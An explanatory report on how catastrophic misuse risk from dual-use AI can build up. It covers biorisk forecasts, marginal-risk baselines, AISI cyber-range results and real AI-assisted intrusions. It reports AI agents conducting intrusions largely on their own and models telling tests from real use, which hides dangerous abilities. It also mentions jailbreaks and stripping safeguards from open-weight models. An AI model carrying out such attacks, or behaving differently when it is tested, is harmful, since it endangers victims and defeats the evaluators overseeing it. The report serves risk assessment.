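# Slowly accumulating catastrophic risk from dual-use AI, and whether monitoring can track it

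## What does it mean for the risk of AI misuse to build up slowly?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence whose useful abilities, such as finding flaws in software or planning laboratory experiments, can also serve an attacker. A program that finds weak points in a shop's website can show the owner what to repair, but it can also show a thief how to get in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, says that systems that write working code also help to create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific literature might help someone plan an attack.

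A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and it loses that status as better models appear. Developers mostly run frontier models on computers they control and give customers access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run it privately. The developer cannot recall those copies. Bengio and colleagues add that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models more easily.

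Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than they would with the other tools available to them. If a beginner bakes a decent loaf with a chatbot's help but would have baked one nearly as good from a cookbook, the uplift is small, even if the advice is impressive. Similarly, marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator changes only after harm has begun. Worn tyres are a leading indicator of road accidents, but they can mislead because many people drive on them and arrive safely. The number of accidents is a lagging indicator, which measures actual harm but comes too late to prevent the accidents it counts. For AI misuse, a model's score on a hacking test is a leading indicator, and the number of firms reporting break-ins is a lagging one.

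### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and this report uses the word in that sense. Existential risk is a smaller class of catastrophic risk, covering human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a world in which people survive with very low wellbeing should also count as existential.

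Chin cites the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a precedent for biological misuse. His precedent for cyberattacks is Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly put about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges out of action. Both fall far below his own threshold for catastrophe, so anyone monitoring the risk of catastrophic misuse has to infer it from smaller events and indirect measurements.

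### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the idea of a slow build-up for the most extreme risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She starts from what she regards as the conventional picture, the decisive hypothesis, on which existential risk from AI concerns abrupt, large-scale events. She quotes Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the usual scenario, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, pursues a badly chosen goal and takes over the resources it needs. The harm comes from a single source, reaches almost everywhere, and meets no resistance.

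Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, has smaller disruptions wearing down society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse with no recovery. She makes four assumptions about how this happens:

- Many AI systems start the trouble, each with a local effect.
- The effects spread along particular connections between institutions and do not reach everything at once.
- Where they meet, they strengthen one another.
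- As they pile up, society loses its capacity to correct itself, so each new disturbance is more likely to make things worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this slow build-up with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, mass surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has destabilised the economy. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down already fragile financial markets, unrest follows, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Her point is that a healthier society might have survived the same attack. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she attaches no probability to any of its steps.

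Kasirzadeh also claims that this view can reconcile two camps that often treat their subjects as separate: researchers who study social harms such as discrimination, false information and surveillance, and those who study threats to humanity's survival. She cites a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak about existential risk, said his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. If social harms can compound into an existential one, the two camps are studying different parts of the same process. This argument depends on the links between those parts being real, and the paper illustrates the links without measuring them. Someone who cares about discrimination for its own sake, and doubts that it leads towards collapse, may gain an ally but has no new reason to worry about extinction.

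Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how a local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the example also supports the objection, since the same connected world absorbed the shock. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and shows where monitoring is needed, but she doesn't explain how to do that monitoring or how to recognise that a threshold is near.

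Deliberate misuse is only one part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. In the 2040 scenario, it covers the attacks on computer systems and the engineered pathogens. The job losses, state surveillance and decay of public debate are outside the scope of this report. A build-up of misuse risk can also matter without ending in extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading of her view that concerns only catastrophe.

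The difficulty with this narrower hypothesis is that misuse may not accumulate. Chin classifies biological and cyber misuse as linear risks, in which a malicious person uses a capable model and harm follows. He reserves the accumulative pattern for a gradual loss of human control over AI. If he is right about how a single attack leads to harm, what could be building up?

One way the risk can build up slowly is that an attack becomes more likely over time. Each attack may follow a short, direct chain of events, but every better or cheaper model increases the number of people able to start one. Vredenburgh argues more generally that each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total probability of disaster, so even a decisive risk can grow through many small choices.

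The targets of an attack can also grow weaker over time, which is closer to the mechanism Kasirzadeh describes. Vredenburgh's everyday example is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves fell too low for it to withstand a shock. After the crisis, central banks turned to stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare under a sudden loss, because they had learned too little by waiting for failures.

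Small steps also make it harder to decide whether to be cautious. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, observes that the verdict depends on what counts as one choice. A single new model adds very little risk and brings real benefits, so the principle probably favours releasing it, even though it may favour caution when all the releases are considered together. And since the limit on risk is vague, nobody can point to the release that crosses it.

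Marginal risk has the same weakness when the baseline moves. If a developer compares each model only with the models already on the market, every increase in risk can look small, even if the total increase over five years is large. The comparison is still worth making because it shows what withholding a particular model would achieve, but it can't show how much risk has accumulated.

### Two meanings of "slow"

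A risk can build up slowly by changing little from one year to the next, as a coastline erodes. An annual review would miss almost nothing, and institutions would have decades to adapt. But people also call a change in risk slow when it is fast and no event marks it, meaning there is no event after which most people responsible for the risk agree that it has grown. For example, traffic through a village might double in three years, and no resident could name the day when crossing the road became dangerous.

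AI fits the village better than the coastline. Bengio and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, AI agents (systems that act with limited human oversight) could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes roughly a year earlier. That is about a threefold increase in a year, so the change is not slow in the way the coastline's is.

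The signs most closely tied to misuse worsened in the same period. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although no outbreak had prompted the change. AI was also used in actual cyberattacks. In an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio discussed one from late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool. He said that AI models' ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use. The attack made news, but it was one of a growing number of cases in which criminals and state-linked groups used AI, so it is hard to treat it as the moment the risk changed.

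The evidence for calling the build-up "fast" concerns what models can do, but risk also depends on whether an attacker has the materials, practical skill and motive. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers hold people back from biological weapons. If those barriers are strong, models' abilities could be rising quickly while the risk of a biological catastrophe rises slowly in the ordinary sense. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so there is less to stop the risk from rising as quickly as the abilities.

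### Could the risk arrive as a jump?

There is a reasonable case that the risk of misuse could rise suddenly, with a single release giving attackers something that no earlier model offered even in part. Bengio and colleagues warn that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and British warnings of a step change in AI's cyber abilities are consistent with this.

This might happen without any sudden improvement in the underlying skill, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn a task that usually fails into one that usually works. In a hypothetical task with ten independent steps, all of which must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes the task in about 60% of attempts.

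The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help may occur. Such an attack would be a marking event, but it would not show that the risk had jumped, because a risk that has built up over years can still cause a sudden disaster. Chin gives a financial example, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour and almost $1 trillion of market value vanished. The shift to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also ends in a sudden event, so both views predict that a catastrophe would look abrupt on the day.

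Evidence from before the risk becomes catastrophic could distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden jump. If the risk rises gradually, successive models should get intermediate scores on the same test, and forecasts based on earlier scores should come close to later ones. Attackers should achieve partial successes before complete ones, and less skilled groups should begin to do what only skilled groups could do before. If the risk jumps, test scores should stay nearly flat until one model scores far above the trend, and there should be few partly successful attacks before then.

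Test results can make gradual progress look sudden. Developers test models at intervals, so steady improvement between two tests can look like a jump. A test that gives credit only for completing all of a ten-step task will hide progress on the individual steps. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release and then seem to have appeared suddenly.

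A gradual rise in risk would probably leave more evidence in cybersecurity than in biology. Cyberattacks are common, so a gradual rise should produce partial successes that investigators can find. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be consistent with a gradual rise, a jump still to come, or no increase in risk.

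## How can the risk rise while nothing happens?

Suppose an attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year and a five in a thousand chance next year. The risk has grown fivefold, but in both years there will almost certainly be no attack. Someone who watches only for attacks will probably see no change. To detect the increase, they would have to track the factors that determine the risk, such as how many people could carry out the attack and how often an attempt would succeed.

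### The parts of a yearly risk

A simple way to estimate the risk from one kind of attack is to multiply four factors:

yearly risk = capable actors × chance that each tries × chance of success × harm

Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected number of successful attacks per year. When that number is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one successful attack. As an invented example, suppose 50,000 people could attempt an attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in five succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1% a year. If a successful attack would kill a million people, the risk is 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though in almost every year nobody dies.

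AI most directly affects the number of capable actors and the chance of success, because it can teach people skills they lack and help them correct mistakes. It may also lead more people to try, by making attacks look easier. And it could increase the harm an attack does, for example by letting one attacker reach many more computers at once.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, quantifies these factors only for epidemics that one to five people start deliberately and that kill more than 10,000 people. He estimates that about 89,000 people could do the technical work today. He then considers an AI system that raises the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by ten percentage points and also gives competent help with planning. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises to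 981,000, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

A count of capable people can overstate how much the risk has grown. Here the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have no doctorate in biology and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He assumes that 0.3 in a million laboratory biologists with doctorates would make an attempt each year, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates. He doubles the rate for graduates in the AI scenario because better odds of success might attract more of them.

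The risk also depends on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that 32% of the people who would put a month into such a project would still be working on it after three months, and 8% after a year. If AI shortened a year's work to three months, about four times as many people would keep working until the end, even if nobody's motives changed.

Righetti's 90% range for today's yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4%, so its upper end is higher than his central estimate for the AI scenario. The sevenfold increase is somewhat less uncertain than either estimate, because some of the biggest unknowns, such as whether a released virus would spread, affect both in the same way. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) reviewed his analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% for today and 0.6% for the AI scenario. Because they had seen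 his analysis, their agreement is weaker evidence than separate estimates would have been.

### From a yearly chance to a decade

The hazard rate, p, is the chance that a given kind of catastrophe happens within one year. The chance of getting through a year without one is 1 − p. If the rate stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

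The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, provides yearly rates for the formula. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That threshold is well below the several million deaths in Chin's definition of a catastrophe. The participants then gave new estimates assuming that AI had reached certain abilities, and again assuming that safeguards were in place.

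The ten-year figures below apply the formula to the median expert's answers. The experts gave estimates only for 2028, so a constant rate over a decade is an added assumption.

| What the experts assumed | Yearly chance | At least one in ten years | None in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test | 1.5% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
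| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% | 88.2% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% | 96.1% |

Even at 1.5% a year, a decade without such an epidemic is about six times as likely as a decade with one, so ten quiet years would hardly help distinguish the two rates.

The first safeguard requires developers to keep frontier models' parameters private and adds protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. The second legally requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together they bring the experts' estimate almost back to where it started. But the 0.4% reflects the median expert's judgement of how well these measures would work, and nobody has measured their effect on epidemics.

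When a risk is building up, its yearly rate rises rather than staying constant. If the yearly chance climbed in equal steps from 0.3% to 1.5% over the ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be just under 9%. Rates can also fall again. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces estimates from an earlier forecasting tournament of the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity. The experts' medians were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100, which is roughly 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050 but only 0.05% a year in the half-century after that. The superforecasters gave 0.25% by 2030, about a fifth of the experts' figure.

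### How far to trust the estimates

Forecasters in the 2025 study also badly misjudged the timing. The test in the table, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team on it until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

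The experts might not put the risk at 1.5% today, because they gave that figure when passing the test seemed years away. An expert who learned that a model had already passed could decide that the world was more dangerous, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed.

A later survey by the same institute fits the second reaction better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did at least $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that forecasters had moved to 1.5%. The question also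 covered laboratory accidents, so some of that 0.3% is unrelated to misuse.

Parry and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the panel could predict the result of a randomised trial of AI help for novices doing laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The forecasters had expected AI to pass a question-and-answer test much later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help in a real laboratory. Because these errors are in opposite directions, there is no simple way to correct for them.

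After learning the trial's result, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found a fivefold advantage, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%, a little more than double the original. The estimate presumably rose less than fivefold because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

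The answers behind the medians varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1% a year, a 200-fold range. At a constant rate, that means a chance of between 0.05% and 9.6% over ten years. Such estimates are too uncertain to show whether society has crossed a fixed limit on risk. They are more useful for comparing scenarios, since most people who give low estimates and most who give high ones may still agree that a particular ability would raise the risk.

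### Several barriers in a row

An attack with several hard steps can become much more feasible while successful attacks remain very rare. In a hypothetical attack with three independent steps, each of which an attacker has a 1% chance of completing, one attempt in a million succeeds. If AI raises the chance of completing each step to 50%, one step at a time, the success rate rises to one in 20,000 after the first improvement, one in 400 after the second, and one in 8 after the third.

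Each improvement multiplies the chance of success by 50, but about 98% of the total increase comes with the third and last one. If there were 20 attempts a year, one would succeed every 50,000 years at the start, every 1,000 years after the first improvement, and every 20 years after the second. After the third, two or three would succeed each year. Anyone counting successful attacks would probably have seen none before the third improvement, although the chance of success had already risen 2,500-fold by then.

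Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the defences against biological terrorism to slices of Swiss cheese, stacked so that the holes rarely line up. They didn't think any single barrier blocks every attempt, or that removing one would make success certain. When several barriers are removed, the effects multiply.

The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that the steps are independent. A person with the patience and training to complete one difficult step is more likely to complete the next. In the extreme case, the same 1% of attackers can complete all three steps and everyone else fails at all of them. The starting chance of success is then 1%, 10,000 times higher than in the independent calculation. Making one or two steps easier leaves it at 1%, because everyone else still fails at a remaining step. If the third improvement then lets the same half of attackers complete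 every step, the chance of success rises to 50%. Related skills therefore make the total increase much smaller in proportion, but concentrate it even more in the last improvement.

A single release could also weaken all three barriers at once, and the years between the first improvement and the last would disappear.

Multiplication also assumes that each step leads directly to the next. Chin notes that such traditional analysis suits linear risks, while feedback loops and cascading failures call for methods that examine a whole system. The damage from a cyberattack that spreads from a power grid to hospitals and banks might far exceed a fixed figure for "harm".

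### Compared with what?

In the three-step example, nearly all the risk seems to come from the model that removes the last barrier, and almost none from the models before it. If the barriers had been removed in a different order, most of the risk would seem to come from a different model. This matters because developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced marginal risk as a framework for judging open-weight models. They objected that researchers often showed that a model gave out dangerous information but didn't check whether a web search would find it too. In the framework's six steps, an analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open-weight models, describes the defences already in place, presents evidence that the models add risk, asks how easily defenders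 could respond, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies and found six incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

The case for comparing models with existing tools is that blocking an open-weight model that only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can do deprives users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this argument and recommends lighter checks for models well below the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) likewise reserves its members' special frameworks for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". The Forum is an industry body whose members benefit from a narrow test, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

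It is difficult to decide what counts as already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines that developers use: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), counts a model's uplift over "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies go further and let themselves weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The paper otherwise considers marginal risk a sensible approach.

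When the baseline moves with each release, small increases compound. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10%, it grows to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10). After 25 releases, it is nearly 11 times that level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such a baseline could produce exponential growth in risk, and objects most strongly to using it for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that comparison with earlier AI can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal.

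A similar-looking rule in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces the old one, which removes the old system's risk. A new AI model is often used alongside existing ones, and old open-weight models can stay in use indefinitely.

A fixed baseline is the obvious remedy. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already on the market. It finds that developers do not consistently state which they use, and recommends that they do so clearly. A developer could report both the risk built up since 2023 and the risk the new release adds.

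A fixed baseline has problems of its own. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, it becomes harder to find test subjects who still work as people did in 2023. The tenth developer may also reasonably object to being held responsible for risk the first nine added, so a rule on total risk would need a way to divide responsibility among them.

A comparison with the world of 2023 also has to account for changes in defences. Kapoor and colleagues ask analysts to anticipate these changes, because the same AI that helps an attacker may help a defender. For example, attackers can use software that searches automatically for security flaws to break into a program, but the program's owners can use it to repair the flaws first. In early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open-weight models for this purpose to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools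 and would invest in using them. If both sides improve at the same pace, the number of capable attackers can grow while the chance that each attack succeeds falls, and the yearly risk may hardly change. If organisations are slow to install the repairs, the chance of success can rise along with the number of attackers.

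## What has AI changed in cyberattacks so far?

Cyberattacks offer the most direct evidence on whether AI is adding to the risk of misuse, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, and real attacks leave traces that investigators can study. By the end of 2026, models had done things in simulations that nobody had documented in a real attack.

### How long a hacking task can a model complete?

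The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks their hacking ability by their cyber time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

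AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Every model gets 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so that results remain comparable over time. This budget is low, and AISI says the results understate what recent models can do.

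AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about an hour and a half at the faster one.

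The February estimate depends on a small number of models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering data collected by METR, a research non-profit. METR uses different tasks, so the similar result makes it less likely that AISI's trend comes from an odd choice of tests.

Two models then exceeded both of AISI's trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It could also no longer measure the models' time horizons precisely, because none of its tasks was longer than 12 hours.

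### Attacks on simulated networks

To take over a company's network, an attacker has to complete many such tasks in a row. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model begins with access to the network, and nobody tries to stop it.

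AISI announced results from a harder range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the models to find.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
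| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each model made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because a model that succeeded half the time would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of solving the range twelve times in a row. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an infrastructure fault cut it short.

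AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

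All three models came out between July and November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). So within five months at most, OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to solving it every time. This looks more like a sudden jump than anything in the time-horizon data. But these results count only complete attacks, so they can hide steady progress on the individual steps.

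AISI also says the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. The behaviour matters more for future risk than the speed or the price, because a model that can only repeat published attacks is limited by what people have already written down.

The same models might fail against a real company for several reasons. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one of the usual Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve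 hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's view that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are in practice. AISI considers the results a lower bound and says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could all improve them. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI did not compare people working with and without the models, so Zero Energy gives no estimate of uplift.

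### What attackers have used AI for

In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. This is the case Bengio discussed, in which hackers allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code. According to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen, Anthropic reported it as the first large-scale cyber-espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen describes a general pattern in which AI carries out much of an intrusion and people step in at critical decision points.

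Anthropic, the main source for this case, could observe how the group used its tool. Outside researchers could not, which makes its account difficult to check. Booz Allen has its own reasons to emphasise how independently AI acts, because it is a defence contractor and wants the United States to develop AI faster for both attack and defence.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* attributes this account to Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company. The attacker gave tasks to Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and left them to work out the steps. The models looked for weaknesses, broke in, and extended the attacker's access to other parts of the networks.

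Check Point counts this as an autonomous AI attack, but a person still decided what the models should do. The case also shows that attackers can do serious damage even if some of the models they use are older. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which is more capable than GPT-4.1, months before the intrusions began.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had targeted about 50 organisations around the world, including government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The group may have broken into far fewer. According to The Straits Times, one AI agent divided each job into smaller tasks and assigned them to other agents, which worked in parallel. In a month, the agents found more than a dozen previously unknown flaws in network equipment. The hackers built the system and chose how to use it, while the agents did much of the searching that would otherwise have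 required a team of specialists. Anthropic, whose product the group used, says it banned the accounts and added monitoring for similar activity.

The most recent evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that sees attacks on many victims. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal. Organisations in several sectors reported that attackers had turned software designed for authorised security testing against them. The software automatically searched internet-facing systems for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. Some services became unavailable, and attackers got into some systems.

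People supplied the software and the targets in these cases. The NCSC says they used cheap open-weight models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers. The flaws were already known and the tools were ordinary, but AI let the attackers work faster and keep trying for longer at low cost. The NCSC's account draws on reports from many organisations rather than one AI developer's records, but it relies on victims noticing an attack and recognising that AI was involved.

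Late in November, an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. TRT Haber describes the attack as AI-assisted and reports that millions of claimants still could not use many of the services on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible, so it is too early to say how much of the attack AI carried out or whether the attacker would have succeeded without it.

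Public accounts contain more information about what the AI did than about how skilled the attackers already were. If a skilled group uses AI to attack 50 organisations instead of the five it could manage before, it makes more attempts, but the number of capable actors stays the same. That number grows when a beginner uses AI to break into a government agency. Both raise the yearly risk, but only the second is evidence that AI is giving people skills they lacked. The Mexican case could be the second kind, but confirming this would require information about the attacker's earlier experience.

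None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe in Chin's sense, such as millions of deaths or the collapse of social order. Stolen records and interrupted benefit payments can still cause serious hardship.

### No new kind of attack, but a "major step change"

The NCSC's two main judgements on AI in late 2026 seem to conflict. Its Annual Review, published on 3 November, covers the year to the end of August. According to *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, the NCSC saw attackers using AI in real incidents, but AI did not enable a new class of attack in any of them. Four weeks after publishing the review, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post headed *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

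The November judgement is about the kinds of attack that people carry out. A familiar kind of attack can still become far more dangerous if attackers can try many more targets in the same time. The agents in Anthropic's September case found new flaws, but attackers have always looked for new flaws, so this was not a new class of attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but is highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to operate on a larger scale.

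The two judgements also rest on different evidence. The Annual Review describes attacks that had happened by the end of August, whereas the December post responds to a test of newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public only in mid-November, so attackers could not have used the public model in any incident the review covers. A later review could reach a different conclusion even if both current judgements are correct.

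Peter Haigh, the NCSC official who wrote the December post, thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some proportion of British company networks without human help. The NCSC gave no figure for the proportion, and its estimate applies particularly to organisations that don't meet its basic security standards. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable, which helps only if someone responds in time. Haigh also wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

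Haigh also told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

Cyberattacks could do much more damage even without a new class of attack. Ten times as many ordinary attacks, with the same success rate and average damage, would do ten times as much harm. Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in his speech launching the Annual Review. Familiar methods are already effective. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways.

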